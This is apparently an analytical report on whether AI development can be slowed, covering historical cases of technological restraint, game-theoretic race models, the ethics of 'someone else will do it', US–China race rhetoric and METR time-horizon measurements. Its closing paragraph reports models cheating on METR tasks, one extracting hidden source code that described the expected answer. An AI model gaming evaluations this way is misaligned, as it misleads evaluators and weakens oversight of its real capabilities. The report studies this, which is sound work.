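Societies may have held back from human cloning and germline editing because people found them morally repugnant or because the benefits would come slowly. A government that edited embryos today to get cleverer engineers would wait more than 20 years for the first of them. Both explanations predict what happened, so these cases don't show which is right. We could tell only if someone found a way to get the benefit quickly.

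### Machines and codes

Barnett and colleagues also list attempts that failed. Catholic monarchies, for example, tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, but this didn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Two more recent failures are closer to AI.

From the 1770s Britain banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Other people smuggled designs to Europe. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, long after that ban had lost most of its purpose.

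Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a warrant decode them. Hardly anyone bought it, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of its export restrictions.

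Both failures fit the hypothesis, since the advantage was large and quick. But nuclear weapons also offered a large, quick advantage, and governments slowed their spread much more successfully. One difference is that a mechanic can carry a design in his head and a programmer can copy a file for free, whereas a country that wants a bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium and run large plants that others may notice. So substitutes and speed don't fully explain the record. It also matters how many people can build the technology and whether anyone can catch them.

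### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. This excludes inventions that people dropped as useless or too expensive, and those they dropped only because they feared for themselves.

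AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with order-of-magnitude estimates for each. The group estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by forgoing nuclear power. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The group puts the loss from not using them for Covid-19 at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The list also includes about a dozen candidates that the group has not investigated, such as weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

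The challenge trials are the most difficult case for Barnett and colleagues, because the benefit was large and fast. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, yet nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. He attributes this to regulators' incentives, since they are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

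Korzekwa also finds that limiting the use of a technology slows its improvement. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, builders learned less, and costs rose. He says safety oversight has raised the cost of building an American plant tenfold. If so, coal and gas were good substitutes for nuclear power partly because restraint had kept it expensive, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of good substitutes as the reason restraint worked.

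He mainly questions who would have captured the value in the three cases. Most of the benefit of faster vaccines would have gone to the public, and it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling them sooner. Their potential gain may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies sell what they build and expect to keep a good part of the gains, so they have more reason to resist restraint than the vaccine makers did.

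Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, draws a bolder conclusion from a longer list of cases. She infers that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most of us assume. American regulators, she writes, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

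Penicillin shows that a large benefit doesn't automatically attract investment. But nobody was holding penicillin back, and once researchers made the effort, the Allied armies had it in large quantities within about five years. AI companies have already made that kind of effort. Grace's regulatory cases are better evidence for her conclusion, because in those cases people who wanted to go ahead were stopped.

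### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases by five features. The entries are approximate. "Capable actors" are those who could have built or used the technology at the time.

| Technology | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of detection | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, immediate | An ally's protection, for some | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Decades for most states; nine have the bomb |
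| Biological weapons | Uncertain, fast | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Many states | Hard | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | Few | Many laboratories | Hard | About seven months, then rules |
| Cloning and germline editing | Uncertain, after decades | Ordinary reproduction | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Cloning since 1996; He edited embryos in 2018 |
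| Nuclear power | Moderate, over years | Coal, gas, hydropower | Dozens of states | Easy | Decades, in some countries |
| Geoengineering | Very large, by mid-century | Cutting emissions | Several states | Easy at full scale | Since the 1970s |
| Covid challenge trials | Large, within months | Ordinary trials | A few drug companies | Easy | Until after the first approvals |
| Textile machinery | Large, within years | Older methods | Skilled mechanics | Hard | Banned for about 70 years, copied within 20 |
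| Strong encryption | Large, immediate | Weaker encryption | Anyone with a computer | Very hard | Less than ten years |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | Disputed | A few companies | Disputed | No lasting restraint so far |

Restraint failed fastest where the technology was valuable, easy to copy and hard to detect. It lasted longest where the benefits were slow to arrive, a tolerable substitute existed or there was a good chance of catching violators, and often more than one of these conditions held.

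People disagree about how large an advantage AI offers. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind quickly. In the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one contributor argues that AI's benefits are far easier to realise than those of a nuclear plant, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Grace replies that an AI which would probably destroy the world is worth nothing to its makers, so no economic force compels anyone to build it. Her argument works only if the people deciding believe that the danger is real and near. She recognises that they may misjudge the danger, or may care more about success now than about harm later.

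Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people want it for. Sharpe borrows the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build systems with one, or perhaps two, of the properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but never all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is intelligent without being general or autonomous. Such tools could deliver many of the medical benefits people hope to get from AGI. They are less useful as substitutes to an employer who wants to replace workers, or to a military commander who fears that the enemy will have autonomous systems.

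On the number of actors, Lovely stresses that advanced models require huge arrays of specialised chips from a very concentrated industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it is harder to keep others from having AI than nuclear technology. They may both be right, about different stages. Training a frontier model takes a data centre, but the trained model is a file that a thief or a publisher can copy, much like Zimmermann's program. Governments could restrain the spread of the bomb after its invention, whereas AI looks easier to restrain before the model exists than after.

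Detection is disputed for a similar reason. A large data centre is hard to hide, but Korzekwa warns that one training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. A nuclear reactor is recognisable much earlier, while it is being built. Inspectors would probably have to know what the computers were doing, which Sharpe expects to be far harder than watching missile silos.

Maas adds that the technologies people abandoned often would have taken a long time to produce uncertain benefits, with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, or had a single institution in charge, or faced a hostile public. AI companies can sell each new model, and no single institution controls them. But public opinion sets AI apart less than Maas supposed in 2022. Lovely reports that in the few polls that asked Americans whether they wanted superhuman AI, large majorities said no.

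### Is AI without precedent?

Lovely argues that people make technology happen and can decide not to. He thinks restraining AGI should be easier in many ways than giving up fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because nobody depends on a technology that doesn't yet exist. He also points out that governments don't simply maximise profits. Ronald Reagan opposed disarmament until the Nuclear Freeze movement brought out millions of people, and he later came close to agreeing with Mikhail Gorbachev to abolish both countries' nuclear weapons.

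Some of Lovely's examples fit the rival hypothesis just as well. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, but manufacturers could develop replacements. America's move away from coal was easier because it had gas, wind and solar power. And Reagan and Gorbachev didn't reach the agreement he cites. Lovely's narrower claim is stronger. He admits that we might build AGI eventually if humanity survives for many millennia, but says that what matters is whether we do so in five, 20 or 100 years.

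Sharpe likewise concludes that societies can choose to hold back a technology, but he also presents most of the best arguments against that view. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere moved them underground and didn't stop the arms race. Many of the successful agreements date from between 1963 and 1975, when the superpowers may have been unusually willing to cooperate. Maas credits Tokugawa Japan with a 250-year ban on firearms, but Sharpe treats the case as a warning that a country that restrains itself alone may fall behind. He also concedes that the economic and military incentives for AGI might be much larger than those for any technology on his list.

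That concession is central to the best reply to both men, which is that no technology societies successfully held back had both AI's commercial value and its military value. Germ weapons had no market. Recombinant DNA had a large one, but nobody expected products such as insulin to give a military advantage. Nuclear technology had both kinds of value, but governments could allow power stations while inspecting them for signs of a weapons programme. Strong encryption is the closest match, since banks and armies both needed it, and efforts to restrain it failed.

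The reply is correct about the precedents, and it should lower anyone's confidence that a ban on AGI would hold, but it doesn't establish that a ban would fail. One person could write an encryption program on a home computer. That seems to have mattered most, and it isn't true of frontier AI. If AI is unprecedented, earlier cases can't guarantee either that restraint would work or that it would fail.

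### How much a small record can prove

Societies have often slowed a technology's spread or changed its form. Nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of 25, and genetic engineers work under containment rules. Examples of every society permanently forgoing a technology that would have been decisive are rare at best, and none of these cases is a clear one.

But the number of decisive technologies is small. Suppose there have been n of them, each with the same independent chance p that the world would forgo it. The probability that the world built all of them is (1 − p)^n. With n = 5, this stays above 5% for any p up to about 0.45. So building all five would be compatible with a chance of almost one in two that the world would refuse the next. With n = 10, the upper limit on p is still about one in four.

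The selection of cases further weakens the evidence. AI Impacts set out to find examples of restraint, and Barnett and colleagues chose failures that support their view. Maas points out that we remember dangerous weapons that were built better than those that weren't, and that we tend to assume the unbuilt ones would never have worked. This bias affects the count of decisive technologies because a technology usually proves decisive only after somebody has built it, so one that the world had refused completely would probably not be on anyone's list.

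The historical record also can't prove that societies will abstain from a technology permanently. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Thirty years without a human clone is a delay, even though it doesn't prove that there will never be one.

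## Does competition leave any company or government free to slow down?

No government hurried to catch up with the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, but many people expect AI to be different. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out an American pause because China wouldn't pause either. According to Axios, he added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." AI companies argue similarly about one another. Anthropic has long justified its work on frontier models by saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety than to leave it to those who care less.

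Both arguments are about stopping alone. Bessent could be right that it would be a mistake for America to pause alone, even if America and China would both be better off pausing together. Whether they could pause together depends on what each would gain by racing while the other paused.

### Two games

In a simple model, two rival companies or countries each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each result is for the rival choosing the row.

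| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 (first game) or 3 (second game) | 2 |

Suppose first that a player whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a player who is certain that the rival will hold back does better by racing.

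A company in this position would still like somebody to stop everyone at once, since that would raise its payoff from 2 to 4. So executives can race and ask governments to slow the race down without contradicting themselves. But then they should welcome rules that also bind their rivals. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular state law, such as that it wouldn't bind Chinese competitors. Still, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain why a company would lobby against a rule that also applied to its American rivals.

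Now suppose that racing alone pays only 3. Racing is still better if the rival races, but holding back is better if the rival holds back, because 4 is more than 3. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare. The right choice depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back:

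expected payoff from holding back = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

expected payoff from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is greater than 2/3. If both players put p at 0.9, both hold back and neither regrets it. If both put it at 0.5, both race, and neither regrets that either, because the other raced too.

If China will race whatever happens, Bessent's conclusion follows in both games. But in the stag hunt, China may refuse to pause only because it expects the United States to refuse.

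### What decides which game it is

The risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma apply only if nothing goes wrong, and whenever anyone races there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves each side with −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 that a player gets if both hold back. The game changes once the risk exceeds one in 15, or about 7%.

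However, a disaster that the rival causes also hurts the player who held back. With a 10% risk, a player facing a rival who races gets 0.8 by racing and −1 by holding back. The player would have to be about 78% sure that the rival would hold back before it made sense to do the same. So a government can be very afraid of AI and still race, if it thinks the danger is coming whatever it does. Only the danger that its own racing adds gives it a reason to stop alone. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to more than 25%, perhaps because both would then take less care, holding back would be better even against a rival who raced.

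Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

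Suppose the risk per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms' options then depend on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may both race or both keep pace with safety. Either pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own plan.
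- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium but both firms racing regardless is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between those cutoffs the firms are in something like a stag hunt, since both would rather slow down together than race together, but each will race against a rival who always races. The temptation to race can be quite small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader who slows down, lets a racing rival catch up and then resumes racing earns only about 1.5% less than one who races throughout. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth, so they slow down at a lower level of danger.

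The model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it. The firms also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

A larger prize makes racing more tempting. If the payoff for racing alone were 50 instead of 5, because the winner would dominate the world permanently, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 77% before mutual restraint was better for each player than racing alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises roughly this concern, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. The temptation is much weaker if rivals can copy each advance within months, because the prize for being first is then much smaller.

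How people behave depends on how large they believe the prize is. Fisher and Severini trace this in Vernor Vinge's work. In 1983, Vinge predicted superhuman machines without relying on any claim about human society. Ten years later, he added that people would stop at nothing to build them first because there was so much to gain. Someone who believes such machines are coming therefore has a reason to act this way, even if that prediction turns out to be false.

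Restraint also depends on how quickly rivals can detect cheating. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each round matters 90% as much as the one before. They agree to hold back, but if either catches the other racing, both race from then on. Keeping the agreement earns each side 4 a round, while a cheat gets 5 a round until the rival finds out and 2 a round afterwards. Cheating unnoticed for k rounds gains more than keeping the agreement only if 0.9^k is less than 1/3, which requires k to be at least 11. If each side would notice within ten rounds, neither gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit when each firm sees only the models its rival has released. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

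This remedy fails if a few rounds of cheating are enough to win outright, because there are no later rounds in which to punish the cheat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster punishment. They argue that if one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by attacking its data centres, and that this threat can deter the attempt. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a sabotaged lone racer gets 0, a 20% chance of sabotage reduces the value of racing alone from 5 to 4, which removes the temptation. But the threat works only if the rival can find the project in time and is willing to risk a war. It also gives both sides a reason to hide their data centres, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

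### Racing to the precipice

In these games a player either races or holds back. Companies also decide how careful to be while racing, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that decision. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
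3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

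Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead implies an e close to 1. Borretti in effect claims that e should be low, because he thinks humans have far more in common with one another than with any superintelligence.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore:

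risk = 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en

When µ, the range of skill among teams, and e, the enmity between them, both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five. The risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins when teams differ a lot in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the weak teams take more risks than the strong ones. If every capability is public, the best team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the second-best team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous. With µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

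| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout the table, risk rises with more enmity and more information. It also rises with more teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. On the whole, though, later work supports the worry about having more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

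Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about rivals' progress is dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency helps. They differ because each team in Armstrong's model chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that secretly speeds up has to expect its rival to speed up too after finding out. Real companies make decisions repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless one of those decisions wins the race.

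The Armstrong model is also pessimistic because it assumes that exactly one team wins, every precaution slows a team down, and no team can stop or make an agreement. The trade-off between safety and speed will be weaker if customers prefer safer systems, or if safety research also makes models more useful. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes any team can eliminate the danger by taking full precautions (s = 1). Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If no company knows how to build superintelligence safely, the safest choice is to wait, which the model doesn't allow.

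The model therefore shows that competition can make each team reckless, but not that the level of recklessness is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues recommend three ways to reduce it: merging teams, making governments less hostile to one another, and having researchers look for methods that don't reward cutting corners.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals use the argument from competition too. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that if this is a good excuse, it will excuse almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer.

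Glover takes the argument seriously because he thinks we should judge acts mainly by their consequences. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) explains the difficulty with this approach. If no single act changes the result, judging acts only by their results seems to give no grounds for condemning any of them. Glover also rejects the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" A state that disarmed because the world would be better if every state did might be the only one to disarm, and its enemies might destroy it. Here he agrees with those who say a country shouldn't ignore what its rivals will actually do.

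Glover replies that the scientist probably does make a difference, in ways the excuse leaves out. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, while other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may also lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the lack of work. And small effects can grow in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped.

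Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic illustrates the point about colleagues. Coxon, a researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving rather than contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. Anthropic can presumably replace him. But Hubinger responded by agreeing publicly that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger would have had no occasion to write that post if Coxon had quietly kept his job.

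Glover admits that such effects won't always be enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes on the essay, mentions another reason to refuse: leaving your share of a common effort to others may be unfair even if nobody has to work harder as a result.

Sometimes an act does make a difference, but one too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal the lunch of a different villager, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet all 100 villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He applies this to harms that come in degrees, but not to elections, where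 an extra vote for a losing candidate changes nothing. The speed of AI progress seems more like the bean case than the election. Each company brings the date of AGI a little nearer, and it can't treat its share as zero just because it is small.

The excuse that rivals would replace any company that quit works only if they would replace it completely. If a leading company quit and its rivals took over its staff, chips and customers, AGI might arrive just as soon. But if the company was six months ahead and its rivals carried on as before, the first AGI would arrive six months later. The delay would be longer if the rivals had been copying the leader, and shorter if they inherited some of its resources. If the company was in second place, its departure might not delay the first AGI at all, although it might reduce the competitive pressure on the leader.

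A six-month delay is valuable if people use it to reduce the danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI will kill everyone, and each extra year of safety work would lower this by two percentage points. Six months would lower it by one point, saving an expected 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. But about 60 million people die each year, and if AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths from the day it arrived, three million people would die during the delay whom it could have saved. On these invented figures, the delay saves many more lives than it loses, and it would still save more if safety work were only a tenth as effective as assumed. Someone who thinks the original risk is tiny, or that extra time wouldn't reduce it, will reach the opposite conclusion.

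Anthropic's argument also depends on who would replace it. Suppose a careful company would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it won the race, and a careless one 30% of the time. If the careful company quits, the risk is 30%. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 20%, so it seems right to stay. But its presence may make the race closer and lead both companies to take less care. If their risks rise to 15% and 45%, the average is 30% again, and staying has not reduced the risk. The Armstrong model gives some reason to expect such an effect, but not how large it would be. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and if he is right, it matters less which of them wins.

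### Is China in the same race?

Bessent's argument assumes that China wants the same prize and will pursue it whatever America does. China's public plans only partly support this. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on putting AI to use, and targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet those adoption targets without building AGI first, or at all.

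Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the same of his company. Published plans also reveal little about secret programmes, and a government that cared mainly about factories and hospitals in 2025 could change its priorities after seeing what American models can do. The claim that "the Chinese won't pause" therefore seems uncertain, because the government's aims are partly unknown and may depend on what the United States does, but the evidence does not show that China would agree to stop either.

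Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that Western accounts of a US–China race to superintelligence go well beyond the evidence that China is taking part in one. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and that both have a rational interest in not destroying themselves. In game terms, he is claiming that the danger is large enough that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, cooperation is possible, but he is too quick to treat it as the natural result. Players in a stag hunt share an interest in holding back, but they may still race because they don't trust each other.

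### How talk of a race can start one

In a stag hunt, talk can change the outcome. In the version where racing alone yields 3, suppose each side thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will hold back. The expected payoff is 3 for holding back and 2.75 for racing, so both hold back. If politicians in both countries then begin to say that the other side will never stop, and each side's estimate falls to 60%, the expected payoff becomes 2.4 for holding back and 2.6 for racing. Both sides race and get 2 each instead of 4, and the politicians can cite the race as evidence that they were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference because both sides would have raced anyway.

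Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleague Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it might discourage cooperation and encourage people to neglect safety.

It is harder to talk a rival out of racing, because a side that intends to race still does better if the other holds back (3 instead of 2), and so would promise restraint whether or not it meant it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. An announcement that you will race is more believable, since it makes your rival more likely to race, which leaves you worse off. To restore trust, a government would probably have to do something it wouldn't do if it were secretly racing, such as admit inspectors. Racing makes this less likely because it encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China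 to work together on safety, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes.

There is a little experimental evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a short, simplified race, and how safely they played was related to what their opponent did and whether they were ahead or behind. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, without registering the hypotheses in advance. The experiment also covered only risks to the individual player, so it doesn't show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

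In a 2022 study described by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such claims can become self-reinforcing, because governments that have made large promises and investments then need to show results.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found the same belief in the US Senate. Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and looked for assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared. Inevitability was one of the three main themes, along with AI's enormous benefits and the need for American leadership. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said, "The AI genie is already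 out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach claims that this logic had a "direct impact" on how the senators saw their role in regulating AI. The study documents the belief but can't establish its effects. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker didn't get it from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal explained his doubt about a pause by comparing AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. That comparison is about competition, and it could equally be a reason to add enforcers. Lobbying or party politics might have prevented strict laws even if every senator had thought AI could be stopped. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare the votes of legislators who held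 the belief with those of similar legislators who didn't.

Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its representatives said that AI was inevitable, but also that anything beyond light regulation might make it stagnate. If regulation could do that, governments have at least some power to slow AI down.

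## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and how far can the trend be projected?

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes about half the time. By March 2026, the best model could do the same with tasks that take at least 16 hours. These figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and are probably the best-known evidence that AGI is close. If growth continues at a similar rate, AI will soon do work that takes people months.

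### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated.
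3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is one half), and β is how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

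METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the people METR times are new to each task and take longer than someone who already knows the project.

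| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which revised its task set that January in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The revision alone raised GPT-5's value, which had been 2 hours 17 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Individual entries are therefore rough, but no plausible error of this kind could reduce a 16-hour value to minutes.

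How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models go into the calculation:

| Doubling time | Data | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| about 7 months | models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 times |
| about 4 months | forecasters' estimate of the current rate, April 2026 | 8 times |
| 89 days | models from 2024 on, as of January 2026 | 17 times |

The four-month figure comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. His colleague Eli Lifland preferred 4.5 months. Starting METR's January series in 2023 instead of 2024 lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to 131, which suggests that the exact number deserves little weight.

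### Why the measurements stop at 16 hours

METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). When a model solves nearly all of them, the results can no longer determine its time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would get almost the same results as one with a horizon of 60. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long ones and relied on estimates for the rest. It therefore warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with this set.

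The models also began to cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

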